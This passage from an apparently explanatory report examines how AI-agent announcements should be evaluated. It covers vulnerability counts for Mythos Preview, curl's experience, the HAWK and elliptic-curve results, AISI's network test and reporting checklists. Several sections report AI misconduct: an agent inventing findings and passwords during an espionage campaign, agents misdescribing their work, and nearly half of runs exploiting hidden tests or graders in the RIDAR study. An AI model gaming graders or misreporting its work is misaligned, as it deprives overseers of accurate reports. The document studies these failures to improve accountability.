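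Agents are also much easier to study than patients, because a company can restart an agent on the same task as often as it likes, while nobody can give one patient both the drug and the placebo from the same starting point. A company therefore has little excuse for relying on a single run when runs are cheap.

Registration is less convincing for AI agents than for drugs, however, because an AI company could run its agent over a weekend, look at the results and then register the study as if it were new. A drug company would struggle to hide a trial of 1,000 patients, because hospitals and ethics committees would know about it. Registration therefore works best with tasks that the AI company couldn't have tried earlier, such as First Proof's sealed problems.

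The full checklist would also be excessive for many announcements. Trials have to report so much because patients take risks and doctors act on the results. An announcement needs a harms section if the agent diagnoses patients or changes a hospital's software, but hardly needs one if the agent plays puzzle games.

The most awkward difference is speed, because a trial can take years and a company may replace its model several times before the results appear. Liu and colleagues left systems that keep learning out of CONSORT-AI because they knew of no real examples in healthcare. Vasey and colleagues accept changes during early studies if researchers report them, but note that some experts think they shouldn't be allowed in a comparative trial. One solution is for a company to register its method instead of its model. It could fix the tasks, the measures and the rules for human help in advance,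 then repeat the study with each new version and publish every result. The model in each study might soon be obsolete, but together the studies would support a claim about a trend.

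## What security researchers have to report

Security researchers often can't publish everything about a finding at once, as medical researchers can with a trial, because the details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. A claim may therefore appear months before the evidence for it, and the field has developed ways for outsiders to judge it in the meantime.

### From private report to public fix

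Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who maintain the software, gives them a fixed time to repair it and then publishes the details. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, promise to publish no later than 90 plus 45 days after Anthropic reports a flaw. Each step on the way adds something to the claim:

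| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Affected version | Which code to examine | Whether the flaw is real |
| Proof of concept, a working demonstration | The flaw is real | Whether it matters in normal use |
| Maintainer's confirmation | People who know the program accept it as a security flaw | How strict those people are |
| Severity score, usually from 0 to 10 | How much damage an attacker could do, on stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions fit a particular user |
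| CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue of flaws | Everyone is discussing the same flaw | Whether it is serious |
| Fix | The maintainers thought it worth changing the code | Whether users have installed the new version |
| Published details | Outsiders can check all of the above | Little, if the details are complete |

A proof of concept is most convincing when a program can judge it. For example, a standard tool raises an alarm whenever software misuses memory. Carlini and colleagues report that they sent the makers of Firefox 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, and that all 112 were real.

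A real bug can still be minor. Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video, but Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would struggle to exploit it. A flaw's age is evidence that people had missed it, but it doesn't indicate how dangerous the flaw is.

### Why a CVE count is weak evidence

If a company reports how many CVEs its agent has found but not how severe they are, 50 trivial flaws look better than one that would let a stranger take over a server. *Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel et al., 2024) found that researchers sometimes request and receive CVEs of questionable quality to support their papers.

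The CVE count also depends on how maintainers classify and report flaws. In Anthropic's (2026) public list of flaws found by Claude, at least four findings have two CVEs each. Other maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool in which AISLE and Mythos both found flaws, have gradually raised their requirements for calling something a low-severity vulnerability, so the same findings would result in fewer CVEs now than a year ago.

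A more useful count would break down the CVEs by severity and program, and include the number of reports the company had sent.

### What fuzzing researchers learned

Researchers were comparing automated bug finders long before AI agents became good at finding bugs. One such tool, a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. Because of the randomness, the same fuzzer may find ten bugs in one run and four in the next.

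*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) examined 32 papers and found problems with the evaluation in every one. Seventeen didn't give the number of trials. The paper recommends running many trials (it used 30) on test programs with known bugs, comparing the results with a relevant baseline, and testing the difference statistically. It also warns against counting crashes, since one bug can cause many.

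Suppose fuzzer A beats fuzzer B in 70% of paired trials. A researcher who runs each once has a 30% chance of picking the worse fuzzer. If the researcher runs 30 pairs and picks the fuzzer that wins the majority, that chance falls below 1%.

This advice is easy to follow, but many researchers didn't follow it. None of the studies listed in *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) had used 30 trials. Schloegel and colleagues later surveyed 150 papers and tried to reproduce the claims of eight using the original researchers' software, but they couldn't fully reproduce those claims. These papers had passed peer review, so there is little reason to expect better from a company's blog post.

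The same advice applies to agents, whose runs also vary by luck. In some cases a company can fairly object to the cost, because 30 repeats of a $20,000 search would cost $600,000. It could instead repeat the search on a few smaller programs and report how much the results varied.

### Planted flaws in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Researchers can measure what share of an agent's reports are correct, but not what share of a real program's flaws it found, because nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. DARPA, the US military's research agency, addressed this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by planting flaws in real open-source software. According to *SoK: DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), the teams had to build fully autonomous systems that could find and patch vulnerabilities in programs written in C and Java.

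Even a known denominator can cause confusion. In the AIxCC final in August 2025, the teams together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the total as 70, so they found 77% and patched 61%. But DARPA also published rates of 86% and 68%, which match the total of 63 challenges given in *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped run the contest. DARPA wrote that teams had patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but that would make the denominator 54 and the rate 80%. In this case, the loose wording made the result look worse.

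DARPA also reported that the share of flaws found had risen from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems surely improved, but the semifinal used five code repositories and the final used 28, so readers can't attribute the whole rise to better systems.

The advertised cost needs similar care. DARPA put it at about $152 per competition task, and compared this with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people for reporting bugs. According to the presentation, $152 is the cost per success. A success could be a demonstration of a flaw, a patch, an assessment of a report or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or enough for about 2,400 successes at $152 each. Divided among the 54 planted flaws, that total is about $6,600 per flaw. This overstates the cost of using only one system, because seven teams were looking for the same flaws, but $152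 is too low an estimate for the cost of discovering a new vulnerability. Neither figure includes the engineers who built the systems.

Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. But the systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, one of which the maintainers discovered and fixed in parallel. The finalists then competed for bonuses by searching important open-source software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The ability carried over to real software, though nobody knows what share of its flaws the systems missed.

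### Mythos Preview and its "thousands" of flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had identified "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" (flaws unknown to the software's developers), many of them critical. At that point, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities.

The claim about severity relied on 198 reports that security contractors had reviewed by hand. Carlini and colleagues write that the contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of cases. They reasoned that if this rate held for the remaining reports, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones. Tom's Hardware criticised this as an extrapolation.

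The 198 cases weren't a random sample, because Anthropic was sending its most severe findings to the reviewers first. Had the sample been random, extrapolating from it would have been reasonable, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%. In May, Anthropic reported on 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. Reviewers judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be of high or critical severity. The April and May measures aren't identical, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the April sample was unusually favourable or the later reviewers were stricter.

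Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the numbers that make this comparison possible. Its dashboard follows findings from discovery to repair. The Decoder recorded the May counts, and the November ones come from Anthropic:

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
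| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The firms have judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, but they have reviewed only 17% of the candidates. The other 31,590 may be of lower quality, since Anthropic prioritizes the severe ones. The definition of "valid" is also generous, since it includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they affect code that hardly anyone can reach.

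Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for this. The rows are therefore not successive stages that every report went through, and the 94% doesn't apply to most of what maintainers received. Anthropic warns that the unreviewed reports may contain false positives.

Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May. The low figure could mean that most of the reports were unimportant, but Anthropic points out that patches take a long time. The totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because they mix reports from last week with reports from last spring. The share patched among reports more than 135 days old, which are past Anthropic's longest deadline, would be much more informative.

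By November, outside firms had confirmed enough flaws to justify the word "thousands", although other Claude models had found some of them and Anthropic had hired the firms. A reader who dismissed the April announcement because maintainers had patched so few flaws would have been wrong about the number of real flaws, but right to doubt how many were severe.

Journalists can also confuse the stages. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* says that Anthropic pointed Mythos at 281 projects, but Anthropic says it scanned more than 1,000. The 281 are probably the projects that had received reports by then, so dividing the number of flaws by 281 would make them seem nearly four times as common per project.

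#### Commitments to secret findings

Anthropic could not publish details of unpatched flaws, so it published cryptographic commitments to them. A hash function converts a document into a short string of characters, and nobody can feasibly write a different document that gives the same string. Anthropic publishes the string at once and the document after the flaw's disclosure period ends. Anyone can then hash the document and check that the result matches the published string.

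A match proves that Anthropic had written exactly that text by the time it published the string. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real, because a mistaken report would also match its hash.

A complete list of commitments can also limit selective reporting, which is more valuable. Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries in November, and withdrawn entries stay on the list with a mark, so outsiders will be able to count them, much as they can use a trial registry to look for unpublished trials. The dates are less reliable because Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and this can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or added it to the list. An outsider's saved copy of the page would be better evidence of when a commitment became public.

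#### Fifty dollars or twenty thousand

Mythos Preview's best-known find is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs. Together they cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues give both figures and warn that the lower one makes sense only with hindsight.

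### What curl's maintainers received

Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, has written unusually detailed accounts of receiving AI bug reports. For a while he mostly complained about "AI slop", meaning long, confident reports of flaws that didn't exist, and the project stopped paying for reports. The reports improved around March 2026. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg says they were arriving at twice the rate of 2025, more than one a day, and that their quality was far higher than ever before. The good reports were also a burden, because volunteers and a few paid developers had to examine each one.

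In May Stenberg received the results of a Mythos scan of curl's roughly 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but only the AI had confirmed them. After several hours of work, curl's security team confirmed only one, which it rated low severity. It judged a second to be an ordinary bug and the remaining three to be false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives.

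Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He had good reasons to be unimpressed, but his evidence is limited to one scan that somebody else ran for him on one project. He also notes that AISLE's system and other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so many of the easier bugs were already gone when Mythos scanned the code.

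The scan was poor evidence that curl had few flaws left. In late May Stenberg expected the year's published CVEs to reach 30 before the end of June. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), he announced that an October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them significant enough to bring the release forward by several weeks. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year, including those 22.

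In November curl joined a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects, and received an email disclosing "45 security vulnerabilities". Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Anthropic could accurately say that 91% of the reports identified real problems, and a critic could accurately say that 89% of the claimed vulnerabilities weren't vulnerabilities. The 91% is close to the share listed as valid on Anthropic's dashboard, which suggests that much of the disagreement over such tools is about when a bug counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg described the reports as high quality but "way too eager" to use the word "vulnerability".

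Few projects have had as much scrutiny as curl, and its maintainers had recently become stricter, so the same scanner might find far more serious flaws elsewhere. Stenberg also says the team spent days on the 45 reports, work that announcements leave out. The most dangerous error was the completely wrong report, which recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

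### Two cryptographic results that outsiders could check

#### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers couldn't forge. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic announced in July 2026 that Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on it. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. One researcher, who wasn't a specialist in this kind of cryptography, occasionally gave the agents advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

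Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and later published a paper and working code with the announcement. According to The Hacker News (2026), the code attacks only HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had provided as a target for researchers, and takes an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a large server. It then signs a message with the recovered key and checks the signature with the official software, so people can see whether the attack works without trusting Anthropic's reasoning.

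The attack remains impractical against the two larger versions intended for real use, and the evidence for its effect on them is a calculation. Anthropic estimates that the work needed fell from 2^150 to 2^108 operations for one and from 2^288 to 2^182 for the other. Its announcement says the attack effectively cuts HAWK's key strength in half, but these exponents fell by 28% and 37%. The attack does roughly halve the "block size", which largely determines how hard the attacker's main computation is. The difference hardly matters to HAWK's fate, but it shows that a claim of "half" is unclear unless it names the quantity that was halved.

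The best confirmation came a day later from HAWK's designers, who had more reason than anyone to find a mistake in Anthropic's work. They agreed that the attack roughly halved the block size, and they withdrew their scheme because the obvious repairs would have made it uncompetitive.

Along with the HAWK result, Anthropic announced an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption standard of its kind. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones but still far too slow to run in full, so researchers can only test its components and check the mathematics. Claude developed it in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Readers have more reason to be confident in the HAWK result than in the AES one.

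The AES work also shows how to report human help. Claude at first insisted that no improvement was possible. Anthropic printed the researcher's replies, including the typing errors, so readers can see that the researcher chose the target and told Claude to keep trying but gave it no cryptographic ideas.

#### The elliptic-curve seeds

Some widely used US digital signature standards, adopted in 2000, rely on numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied them without explanation, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. The best available story was that an NSA employee had derived them from a joke sentence that he later forgot.

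In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* reported that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from the computer's clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had organised a reward for finding out where the seeds came from, so he had a reason to check. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), he explains that he wrote his own version of the method, and he lists the exact second in 1997 or 1998 that produces each of the main curves.

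This is overwhelming evidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and every published seed in Valsorda's list is among the first 7,026 candidates for its starting time, so the method can produce at most about 440 billion seeds for that period. There are 2^160 possible seeds, so the chance of a given one matching by accident is about 3 in 10^37. Even if Claude had tried a million wrong methods first, coincidence would not be a plausible explanation.

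Valsorda also reports that the method yields roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and that nobody has found out why the agency skipped the others. He allows for this in his conclusion about security, estimating that even if the NSA had been free to pick any starting time and skip some results, it would have had about 2^30 choices. The best-known proposal for hiding a weakness assumed 2^70.

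Anyone can check the seeds, but we have only Anthropic's word for how Claude found them. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke sentence, and had an answer in under 30 minutes. That is plausible, but the exact match doesn't show how long the search took.

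### The UK institute's network test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, provides a good example of how to state the conditions of a result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help. Each condition changes what a reader can conclude:

| Condition | How it affects the claim |
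|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards switched off | The result measures what the models can do, not what the public versions will agree to do |
| No active defenders | A real company might notice the attack and respond |
| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | The task was easier than AISI intended, and it is hard to say by how much |
| Stronger security than AISI's earlier network, with no planted way in | The models couldn't succeed by finding a route that the designers had left for them |
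| Median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra | Success didn't depend on an enormous budget |

AISI also ran the test more than once. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. AISI's phrase "every completed run" leaves out that run, but counting it as a failure would still give a success rate of 92%. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22%, so the result doesn't show that the model almost never fails.

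The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same network. This supports the claim of progress much better than a comparison with AISI's previous announcement would, because that announcement covered an easier network. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the easier network, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The average helps distinguish a model that nearly succeeds every time from one that usually fails early.

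Some of the press coverage was careful too. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, doesn't mention the safeguards, but the summary mentions that they were off and that there were 12 runs.

### Anthropic's espionage report

Companies also announce what criminals and spies have done with their agents. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic said the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

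The percentage has the usual problem with units, since people chose the targets and made the most important decisions. It also measures effort rather than success. Anthropic disclosed that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. An agent that spends hours pursuing its own false claims does a larger share of the work without achieving more.

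Several security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files, that defenders use to check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Outside investigators could also have used them to test Anthropic's account and its identification of the group.

A company can have good reasons to withhold such traces. They may identify victims or reveal how much investigators know, and others could use detailed records of the agent's work as instructions. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. But withholding the traces also prevents readers from checking the claim. It would help if a victim, a government agency or a competing security firm examined the evidence and publicly confirmed the main facts. Anthropic could also have published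 hashes of its records and released the records themselves once the danger had passed, as it later did for software flaws.

Without such confirmation, the report of false passwords is easier to believe than the 80 to 90% figure, because only the latter makes Claude look good. Readers also most need traces for that figure, or at least a definition of what Anthropic counted.

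## Reporting standards proposed for AI agents

The rules of medicine and security research only partly fit AI agents, so several groups have proposed standards specifically for agents. All are voluntary, but readers can use them to learn what to look for in an announcement, and some include evidence of how often developers already provide that information.

### What research systems disclose

Tianyu Ding and three colleagues compiled the survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, which measures current practice. They screened 125 candidates, kept 35 and read 26 closely, of which 24 were systems that somebody can run. They recorded seven things about each:

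| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Stages of research the system handles alone | An "AI scientist" may only write code or review papers |
| Level of autonomy | The developer may have claimed more than it showed |
| Who or what judged the output | An AI judge and a human expert miss different errors |
| Released code, prompts, random seeds and traces | Outsiders need them to repeat or inspect a run |
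| Points where people come in | A template supplied by a person may contain the hard part |
| How the developer checked for novelty | The result may already be in print |
| Number of attempts and selection rule | The result may be the best of fifty |

The survey turns this audit into a checklist for reviewers. For each disclosure, it lists the failure the disclosure guards against and the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept. Setting a minimum is sensible because "we checked the literature" could mean a week of library research or a single question to a chatbot.

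Developers had released code for 20 of the 24 systems (83%), prompts for 17 (71%), and seeds or traces for only nine (38%). A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run so that others can repeat it. The survey also found that 21 systems (88%) involve a person at one or more points. The other three run by themselves once started, so their developers had no later human involvement to report.

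Readers can learn from code what a system can do, but they need a trace to see what it did in the run that produced the announced result. Released code may not work, and Ding's team didn't test whether it did. They cite other researchers who tried to replicate 18 published studies that relied on language models and couldn't fully reproduce any of those that would run.

The survey's 83% for code is fairly solid, but its 67% for disclosing attempts and selection and its 38% for novelty checks are rough guides. One person classified all the systems, and a second independently classified ten chosen at random. The two agreed on released artifacts in 90% of cases, but on selection and novelty in only 60%, and on autonomy in 50%. The second person read only abstracts, which rarely mention such details, so missing information probably explains part of the disagreement. Still, two people who each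 answered "yes" at random two-thirds of the time would agree 56% of the time. Developers' answers would be more consistent if a reporting standard required two numbers, the attempts made and the results published, instead of a general instruction to "disclose selection".

The coders also looked at nine systems described as closed loops, in which the results of one experiment feed into the next. Seven relied on an internal score for this feedback, and the released material for an eighth didn't show how the feedback worked. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system from 2020 that predates language-model agents, used physical measurements to choose the next experiment. When a company announces that its agent "learns from its own experiments", readers may want to find out what determines whether an experiment succeeded.

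### What mathematicians asked OpenAI to publish

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI hadn't yet released the results and wanted advice on how to do so.

The advice came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead, with OpenAI's agreement. They are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that, apart from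 confidentiality requirements, they signed nothing that limits what they say in public.

AGMAI surveyed mathematicians, received over 600 replies and published its recommendations on 29 September. The first recommendation in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) is that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October release, in effect rejects this by saying that it is important to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics.

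The other requests are for companies that carry on anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. For results that nobody yet understands, AGMAI asks for much more, and OpenAI met some of it:

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Search the literature, cite earlier ideas and write readable papers | OpenAI promised better citations and exposition in future |
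| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Not met: OpenAI used its own GitHub repository, but was exploring alternatives |
| Name the model | Not met: "an internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Met for ten results |
| Give the time taken and estimated cost for each result | Partly: estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, averaging about three hours |
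| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state how far this has gone | Partly: 42% had a complete Lean proof by 10 October |
| Report how many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve, and how the company chose the problems | Partly: a total of about 4,000 problems |
| Fund work to understand the results, with independent nonprofits deciding who gets the money | Partly: OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

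OpenAI had only a week between the recommendations and the release, which reasonably excuses weak literature searches but not failing to name a model or copy a prompt from a log, since those tasks take little time. The count of ten comes from Leech and colleagues, who also object that OpenAI called its summaries "reasoning traces". AGMAI had asked only for a summarised chain of thought, so the summaries meet its request for those ten results, but readers can't use them to check each step the model took.

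An average time is a poor substitute for the time each result took. If 371 results had taken two hours each and one had taken 374 hours, the average would still be three hours. The partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis may well have been such an outlier.

AGMAI's requests for the initial release cover problems the model failed to solve, but not how many times it tried each problem. A company could meet these requests without readers being able to tell whether the model needed one attempt to solve a problem or fifty.

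Other mathematicians have made broader appeals, such as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which has recommendations for individuals, institutions, governments and industry. UC San Diego's *The Leiden Declaration provides a framework for human-centered math research* describes the complaint behind the declaration, that AI companies are "less than transparent" about how they solve problems and what data they train on.

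### Comparing claims with the record

Disclosure helps most when somebody compares the records with the claims. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin et al., 2026) automates this comparison for research agents. One agent reads the research agent's trace one segment at a time and keeps a notebook of the task's goals, constraints and experimental results. It sorts anything suspicious under experiments, plans, claims or use of sources, and answers a set of questions about each item. A second agent, which uses another company's model, checks these suspicions against the trace and looks for problems the first agent missed. Conventional software checks the cited passages and important numbers.

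Readers can test an announcement's wording similarly. "Verified" requires a recorded check which the result could have failed, "first" requires a search for earlier work, and "better" requires a comparison under similar conditions. If an agent ran three of twenty planned tests and the company wrote that it had "verified the program on the full test suite", the record contradicts the claim even if the program works perfectly.

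Siow and colleagues tested their system on 60 traces that human experts had annotated. About 87% of its findings matched a problem the experts had marked, and it found 83% of the problems they had marked. They then ran it on 300 new traces, from six combinations of model and harness. It reported 3,964 violations and found at least one in 299 of the traces. If it was as accurate on the new traces, about 510 of the reported violations were false alarms and it missed about 690 real ones, so the total is probably about right.

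The figure of 299 out of 300 counts a minor overstatement the same way as an invented experiment, so the breakdown by type is more useful. Manipulated reporting and inflated contributions made up 57.6% of the findings, so the most common problem was that agents misdescribed work they had done. This fits Alfaqeeh and colleagues' finding that most unsupported numbers in agents' papers were real numbers from the wrong place.

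The two studies differ more on cheating. Alfaqeeh and colleagues rarely saw it, but Siow and colleagues found that 48.3% of runs exploited the test cases or the grader in tasks where an agent had to improve a score. Siow and colleagues had deliberately left hidden test files within the agents' reach and told the agents not to use them to develop methods. Their result shows what agents do when such a shortcut is available, but it is weaker evidence of how often they cheat in a well-protected test.

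A version of the system that gave agents feedback while they worked cut the average number of violations left at the end from 14.9 to 9.4. The same model gave the feedback and helped count the remaining violations, so some of the drop may come from agents learning to pass that model's checks. A company could still run a similar audit before an announcement and publish the number of unsupported claims it found. Outsiders would need the traces to do the same.

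### Faults in the benchmarks

An honestly reported benchmark score can still mislead if the benchmark awards points for the wrong thing. In 2025 Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help researchers find such faults. It covers whether an agent needs the skill being tested to complete a task, whether a passing grade means that the agent succeeded, and whether the benchmark's makers report its known weaknesses.

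Zhu and colleagues give the example of τ-bench, which simulates customer service. In some tasks a customer asks for something the company's rules forbid, so the right outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks. If a company reports that its agent scored 50% on those tasks, the score therefore overstates the agent's skill. They also found that SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that Cognition used for Devin, has too few tests to catch some wrong solutions.

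"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" estimates that faults in a benchmark's tasks or scoring can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so a reported 40% could correspond to a true rate of 20%. Applying the paper's checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit known security flaws, reduced the benchmark's overestimate of performance by 33%. The checklist is mainly for people who build benchmarks, but readers can borrow one check from it by looking for the score of an agent that does nothing.

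### Objections to disclosure

Companies have some good reasons to keep details private, though few of these reasons apply to every item:

| Disclosure | Trade secrets | Misuse | Cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, successes and selection rule | Can publish | Can publish | Low |
| Number, timing and kind of interventions | Can publish in words | Can publish in words | Low if staff keep a record |
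| Model name, time and cost | Can publish, rounded if necessary | Can usually publish | Low |
| Exact prompts | May need to withhold | Withhold if they would help an attacker | Low |
| Full traces | May need to withhold | Withhold if they would help an attacker | Moderate, because staff must remove private data |
| Search for earlier work | Can publish | Can publish | High |

#### Trade secrets

Companies compete partly on their prompts and harnesses, and rivals could use detailed traces to train their own models, so it is fair to withhold all three. The same argument is weak for totals, such as the number of problems an agent tried. Knowing that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems may tell a rival something about its budget, but almost nothing about how to build the model.

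A company can also report interventions without publishing its exact prompts. For First Proof, OpenAI said that staff had suggested retries, but not how often. A sentence such as "staff suggested a retry on three of the ten problems, once each" would have given readers much more information without revealing any more of its technology. If the exact wording matters later, a company can publish a hash of its prompts now and the prompts when they are no longer commercially sensitive, as Anthropic does with its reports of security flaws.

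#### Misuse

Publishing a prompt that led an agent to a working cyberattack could help criminals repeat it. Security researchers deal with this by waiting for a patch before they publish, but no patch can remove the danger of a trace that explains how to make a dangerous pathogen. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites a 2020 argument by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe that whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders depends on the field, and that AI researchers shouldn't simply copy the rules for software flaws.

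This objection doesn't apply to most of the summary figures. An attacker gains little from learning that an agent succeeded in 11 of 12 runs with two interventions. The cost is slightly more sensitive, since a low figure could encourage people to try, but AISI published a median cost of $168 for its network test without giving attackers instructions. For a theorem in pure mathematics, the risk of misuse is a poor reason to withhold even the prompts.

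#### Cost

A company's servers normally already record much of the information, including the model, the prompts, the running time and the number of tokens, and a program can export it. Expert work costs far more. Having a specialist spend one eight-hour day searching the literature for each of OpenAI's 372 groups of results would cost about $300,000 at $100 an hour. That is between 7% and 75% of the cost of running all 4,000 problems, based on Leech and colleagues' very rough estimate of computing costs and assuming that failed problems cost as much as solved ones.

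OpenAI can afford that, but a small start-up may not be able to. AGMAI sensibly calls for formal proofs only "as far as possible". If formalising a proof would cause an unacceptable delay, the company should state clearly how much of it a computer has checked. The same rule would work for literature searches. A company that has not searched for earlier solutions could simply say so, which would have prevented most of the embarrassment over the Erdős problems in October 2025.

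#### Checklists met in form only

Companies could also fill in a checklist without telling readers much. A company can tick the box for prompts by publishing ten sets of them, and can truthfully report no interventions if it counts only typed mathematical hints. Similarly, medical journals that endorsed CONSORT still published trials with unexplained changes to their outcomes.

Asking for numbers and definitions makes it harder for a company to comply without telling readers anything useful. "Human help: disclosed" tells them almost nothing, while "four interventions, counting every message after the first prompt" is a claim that an outsider with the trace could disprove if it were wrong. Who chooses the examples also matters, because a company may pick its tidiest results. If outsiders drew ten of the 372 groups at random and found no human hints in their traces, readers could be fairly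 confident that hints had contributed to no more than about a quarter of the release.

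## Outside evaluators and legal duties

Nobody outside OpenAI can read the traces behind ten randomly chosen results unless OpenAI lets them. Outsiders can check a published proof, but they can't rerun an unreleased model, count its failed attempts or search the company's internal logs. For claims that depend on such evidence, readers need either an evaluator with access or laws that give the company a reason to be accurate.

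Outsiders can't check every claim by waiting for a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Similarly, testing a company's public model would do little to check a claim that agents speed up its internal research.

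### Degrees of independence

A company can call an evaluation "independent" whenever an outside organisation carries it out. Four questions help readers judge how independent it was:

| Question | More independent | Less independent |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The evaluator's own funders | The company, which may offer more work later |
| Who chooses the questions? | The evaluator | The company |
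| What can the evaluator see? | Anything relevant, including failed runs | Files that the company selects |
| Who can edit or delay the report? | Only the evaluator | The company, for any reason |

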